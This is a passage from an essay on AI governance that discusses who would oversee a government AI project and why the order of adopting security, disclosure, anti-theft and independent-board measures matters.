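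Nearly all of these bodies would sit inside the project or the executive branch, so they guard better against accidents than against a president who wants to misuse what the project produces. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar suggested, as a partial remedy, giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

### When the order matters

The order of adoption matters little for cheap, easily reversed measures, but it matters more when one measure does harm until another is adopted. Suppose strict security is worth −1 by itself, because it hides progress, but security and mandatory disclosure together are worth +4. Adopting security first is then worthwhile only if disclosure has more than a 20 percent chance of following. Adopting disclosure first is also risky, because an agency might collect secrets before it can protect them. A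 law that starts both requirements on the same day avoids these problems but may be harder to pass.

A company can write a contract for outside testers in weeks, but the most secure data centres take years to build. A company building one should plan for testers' workspace, computing power and supervision from the start, because adding them to a finished building would be much harder.

Protection against sabotage and protection against theft also call for different sequences, because a company can usefully start on the first by itself, while the second is better suited to a rule that binds all companies. In Karnofsky's example, ten companies have similar models. If three of them make their models safe from sabotage, the world has three reliable models instead of none. But if three make theirs impossible to steal, a spy can rob one of the other companies, so the benefit comes only when nearly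 all ten are secure. A company whose model is far ahead of the rest is an exception.

Order matters most when the first measure gives someone the power to block the second. Toner wants anyone who thinks concentrating power is necessary to plan in advance what the guardrails will be and how to disperse the power afterwards. If a government merged the leading companies into one project and promised an independent board later, the project's leaders would have strong reason to delay the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal authority over decisions such as whether to train a new model. Congress would have the most leverage to insist on this before the project began.
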